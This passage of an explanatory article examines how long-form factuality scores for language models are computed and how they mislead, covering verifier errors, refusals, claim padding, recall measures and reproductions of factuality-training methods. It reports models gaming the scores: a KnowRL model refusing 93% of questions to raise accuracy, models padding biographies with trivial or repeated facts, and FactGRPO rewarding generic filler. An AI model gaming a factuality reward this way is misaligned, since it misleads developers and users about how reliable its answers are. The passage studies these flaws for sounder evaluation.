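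A score close to the human one can mean little. In the bottom row, tossing a coin for each claim gives a score within 9 points of the human one for two of the three systems, closer than Llama with passages came.

### When wrong verdicts give the right score

A score can be accurate even if many of the verdicts behind it are wrong, because wrongly accepted claims can offset wrongly rejected ones. Suppose that 60 of a model's 100 claims are true, and the verifier wrongly rejects 10 of these and wrongly accepts 10 of the 40 false ones. It has then accepted 50 true claims and 10 false ones, so the score is the correct 60%, although a fifth of the verdicts are wrong.

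The FActScore study also found that the evaluator that was better at identifying unsupported claims gave less accurate overall scores. ChatGPT with passages had an F1 for unsupported claims of 87.5% on InstructGPT's biographies and 80.2% on ChatGPT's own biographies, compared with 83.2% and 70.5% for Llama with both tests. Yet ChatGPT's scores for the two systems were 5 and 7 points too high, while Llama's were within 2 points. Most of ChatGPT's errors were unsupported claims that it accepted, which raised its scores. Llama made errors in both directions, and these partly cancelled out.

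The cancellation in the example works only at 60%. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give the general formula for the expected score:

expected score = θ × s + (1 − θ) × (1 − r)

where θ is the true share of correct items, s is the share of correct items that the verifier accepts, and r is the share of incorrect items that it rejects. In the example, s is 50/60 and r is 30/40. If the same verifier checked a model with 90% true claims, the expected score would be 0.9 × 5/6 + 0.1 × 1/4, or 77.5%. For a model with 20% true claims, it would be 36.7%. The verifier makes weak models look better than they are and strong ones worse, and it shrinks a real gap of 70 points to about 41.

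If s and r are known, the formula can be reversed:

θ = (score + r − 1) / (s + r − 1)

For the stronger model, this gives (0.775 + 0.75 − 1) / (0.833 + 0.75 − 1), or 90%. But estimating s and r requires human labels. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, getting a 95% interval narrower than 10 points takes about 200 labelled items. Claims from the same biography often share errors, so a factuality score would probably need more labels.

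Measuring s and r once and using them to correct every model's score works only if the verifier makes errors at the same rates on every model's output, according to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026). The FActScore results suggest that these rates differ between models. Llama with passages scored ChatGPT above PerplexityAI, although human raters had scored PerplexityAI 13 points higher. If Llama's error rates had been the same for both systems and its verdicts better than chance, the system with more true claims should have scored higher.

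### Raising the score without more truth

A model can improve its score by declining difficult prompts, since the average leaves them out. Amatya and colleagues found a clear case in KnowRL, a method for training models to be more factual. They gave its released model 500 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. It refused 93% of them and answered two correctly, while the model it was trained from refused 10% and answered nine correctly. Because accuracy was calculated without the refusals, it still rose from 2.00% to 5.71%.

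Declining to answer isn't necessarily bad. The KnowRL model also gave far fewer wrong answers, about 33 instead of 440. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% of SimpleQA questions and got 26% wrong, while the older o4-mini declined 1% and got 75% wrong. They answered similar shares correctly, 22% and 24%. Most users would presumably prefer gpt-5-thinking-mini, but a score that leaves out refusals should appear alongside the refusal rate.

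A model can also answer every prompt but make only safe claims. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, point out that repeating "Biden is a human" ten times would earn a perfect score. To test this, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to write biographies full of either trivial or repeated facts. Their remedy, Core, filters the claims before the verifier checks them.

| Measure | Normal biographies (%) | Trivial facts (%) | Repeated facts (%) |
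|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 54.0 | 83.0 | 78.0 |
| FActScore with Core | 49.6 | 36.2 | 21.9 |
| SAFE | 61.7 | 84.8 | 80.6 |
| SAFE with Core | 61.3 | 29.6 | 14.5 |

Core gives each claim a weight of −log p, where p is the claim's estimated probability given a statement that is true of almost anyone in a biography, such as "X is a person" or "X is famous". It uses whichever of these statements makes the claim most likely. With natural logarithms, a claim with a probability of 0.95 has a weight of about 0.05, and one with a probability of 0.05 has a weight of about 3. Core also uses an entailment model to find pairs of claims in which one implies the other. It then chooses the set of claims with the highest total weight that includes at most one claim from each pair. The score is the share of the chosen claims that the source supports.

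For example, a sentence about the astronaut Michael Collins might yield the claims that he was a pilot, that he was the Command Module Pilot, and that he was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11 in 1969. Each claim implies the ones before it, so Core should keep only the last, which is the most informative.

The Core filter removes the reward for padding, but it depends on the models that judge entailment and probability. It also changes some scores for ordinary text. With Core, the SAFE score of normal answers to medical questions fell from 83.4% to 71.3%, so scores with and without the filter aren't comparable.

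### Measuring what an answer leaves out

Core can't detect missing information. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that is mostly accurate but omits how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. FActScore measures precision, the share of the model's claims that are supported. Detecting this omission requires measuring recall, which *LongRecall* (2025) defines as the share of facts in a reference list that the answer covers.

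An easier substitute sets a target number of supported claims, K, and gives full recall to any answer that reaches it. If an answer has S supported claims, its recall is the smaller of 1 and S/K, regardless of what the claims are about. With a target of 20, for example, an answer with 12 supported claims has a recall of 60%. F1@K combines this recall with precision.

The choice of K is largely arbitrary. Researchers often use the median number of claims that a group of models produced, so adding a model that makes many claims lowers the other models' scores. Amatya and colleagues found that the same biographies by one model had an F1@K of 0.442 when K was 5 and 0.331 when K was 29. In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) object that the number of facts a good answer needs depends on the question, so it can't be established from how models behave.

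Recall can be measured against a reference list of facts. To build the list, a program retrieves documents about the prompt from Wikipedia or a search engine, extracts facts and merges duplicates. A language model rates each fact from 1 to 5 for its relevance to the question and its centrality to the subject. These ratings become weights, so that leaving out a minor fact lowers recall less than leaving out a major one. If three facts have weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25 and an answer covers only the first, its plain recall is 33% and its weighted recall is 1/1.75, or 57%.

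On biographies, all six models tested had lower recall (completeness) than precision. GPT-4o-mini had a precision of 13.3% and a recall of 9.1%. But on LongFact, a set of detailed questions on 38 topics, three of the six had higher recall than precision. The very low precision on biographies suggests that the search retrieved too little evidence. That would affect recall as well, because a reference list can only include what the search found.

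### What happens when models train on these scores

A weakness in a factuality score matters more when developers use the score as a training reward, because the model may learn to exploit the weakness. In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues reported an attempt to reproduce five methods that train models to be more factual: FLAME, FactAlign, KnowRL, FactGRPO and FAITH. The published gains were hard to compare because the five papers had no base model or test set in common.

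The researchers first repeated each method in its original setup, as closely as the released materials allowed. They could not fully reproduce the published results of any method. FLAME improved the FActScore of biographies by 2.6 points over ordinary training, compared with a published gain of 5.6. Its developers had also reported no loss of helpfulness, but in the repeated test a judge preferred FLAME's answers to those of the ordinarily trained model 38% of the time, compared with the published 51%. FactAlign's released model scored 2.7 points higher than the model it started from, but a smaller model that the researchers trained with the method, without part of the original data, lost 2.6 points.

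They then applied all five methods to the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, and scored the results with VeriScore, using web search for evidence. The table shows the results for 490 biographies. In the last two columns, a claim counts only if another language model also judged it relevant to the prompt.

| Method | Claims per biography | Precision (%) | Precision, relevant claims only (%) | F1@20, relevant claims only |
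|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 27.6 | 35.1 | 28.3 | 0.325 |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 33.8 | 29.4 | 0.324 |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 34.3 | 28.4 | 0.326 |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 28.1 | 23.7 | 0.291 |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 34.2 | 30.1 | 0.342 |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 37.4 | 37.2 | 0.036 |

Only two of the improvements in the table are statistically significant. One is FAITH's precision on relevant claims, but its biographies averaged three words. The other is FactGRPO's F1, which rose by 0.017, but this gain is not significant if the target number of claims is 23 instead of 20. On general factual requests and two sets of short questions, no method significantly improved on the original model.

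These results show that the published gains are less robust than they seemed, but they don't prove that the methods can't work. The researchers trained each method only once, adjusted a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model, and gave FactGRPO about a tenth of its published training.

FactGRPO's main reward is S/(1 + T), where T is the number of claims and S is the number supported. It gives credit for any supported claim, relevant or not. When asked for a biography of Diego Suarez, a garden designer, one trained model wrote that it had no information about him and then described garden designers in general. This answer scored 0.93, where the maximum is just below 1. About 36% of FactGRPO's biographies contained such filler, but the figure ranged from 36% to 46% across the methods that wrote long answers. The study therefore shows that the reward gives credit for filler,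 but it doesn't show that training on the reward produced more of it.

### How much the measurement itself moves the score

Amatya and colleagues found that choices in the evaluation changed the scores more than the training methods did. Besides the 20-point drop when Wikipedia replaced the web as evidence, counting only relevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on general requests. Two scoring runs on the same answers extracted identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. FAITH's precision on general requests was 10% if answers without any claims scored zero and 78% if the average left them out.

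Two of the researchers also checked 300 claims by hand. On the claims where they agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of those it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. If those rates applied to all claims, a reported precision of 35% would mean a true precision of about 57%. The sample is too small and selective to use as a correction, but it suggests the scores are too low.

Replacing the verifier can have a similar effect. In *OpenFActScore*, Lage and Ostermann (2025) replaced the commercial models in FActScore with open ones, which anyone can download. They tested four open models as verifiers on the original human-checked claims.

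| Verifier | InstructGPT (%) | ChatGPT (%) | PerplexityAI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 |
| Gemma | 48.8 | 60.0 | 67.3 |
| Llama 3.1 | 45.3 | 56.7 | 62.5 |
| Qwen | 42.8 | 49.7 | 52.6 |
| Olmo | 67.1 | 78.4 | 82.4 |

All four evaluators ranked the three systems correctly, but Olmo's scores were 11 to 25 points too high. Qwen's score was almost exact for InstructGPT but 19 points too low for PerplexityAI.

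Lage and Ostermann then used Olmo to split biographies and Gemma to judge the claims, and scored ten models that Min and colleagues had tested. Their scores correlated at over 0.99 with both sets of original estimates. Yet GPT-4 scored 50% with Olmo and Gemma, compared with 73% and 60% in the two original versions, for the same biographies. A high correlation means that the scores rise and fall together, even if one set is much lower. It is also easier to achieve when the models being scored differ widely, as these did (9% to 50%). It is weak evidence that the method can correctly rank two models a point apart. One original version put GPT-4 slightly ahead of ChatGPT and the other slightly behind.

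Scores from different papers aren't comparable unless the whole procedure is the same, including the prompts, the splitter, the evidence and the verifier. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports results on FActScore's prompts, but these are not FActScores, because OpenAI's o3 model listed only the relevant claims in each answer and checked them on the web. With web access, gpt-5-thinking had an error rate of 1.0% and o3 had 5.7%, according to the chart *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. Subtracting 1.0% from 100% doesn't give a figure comparable to ChatGPT's 2023 FActScore of 58.3%, because that study used only Wikipedia as its source and counted irrelevant claims against the model.

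OpenAI also published the average number of correct claims per answer for a separate test on prompts typical of ChatGPT users. In *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, gpt-5-thinking has an error rate of 4.5% and averages 7.2 correct claims per answer, while o3 has an error rate of 12.7% and averages 7.7. The newer model made slightly fewer correct claims, but the difference is far too small to explain its lower error rate.

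At such low error rates, the grader's mistakes matter more. In this second test, people agreed with the grader on 75% of claims, although OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the grader was often right. If a grader wrongly rejected one true claim in a hundred, a model that made no errors would still have a measured error rate of 1%.
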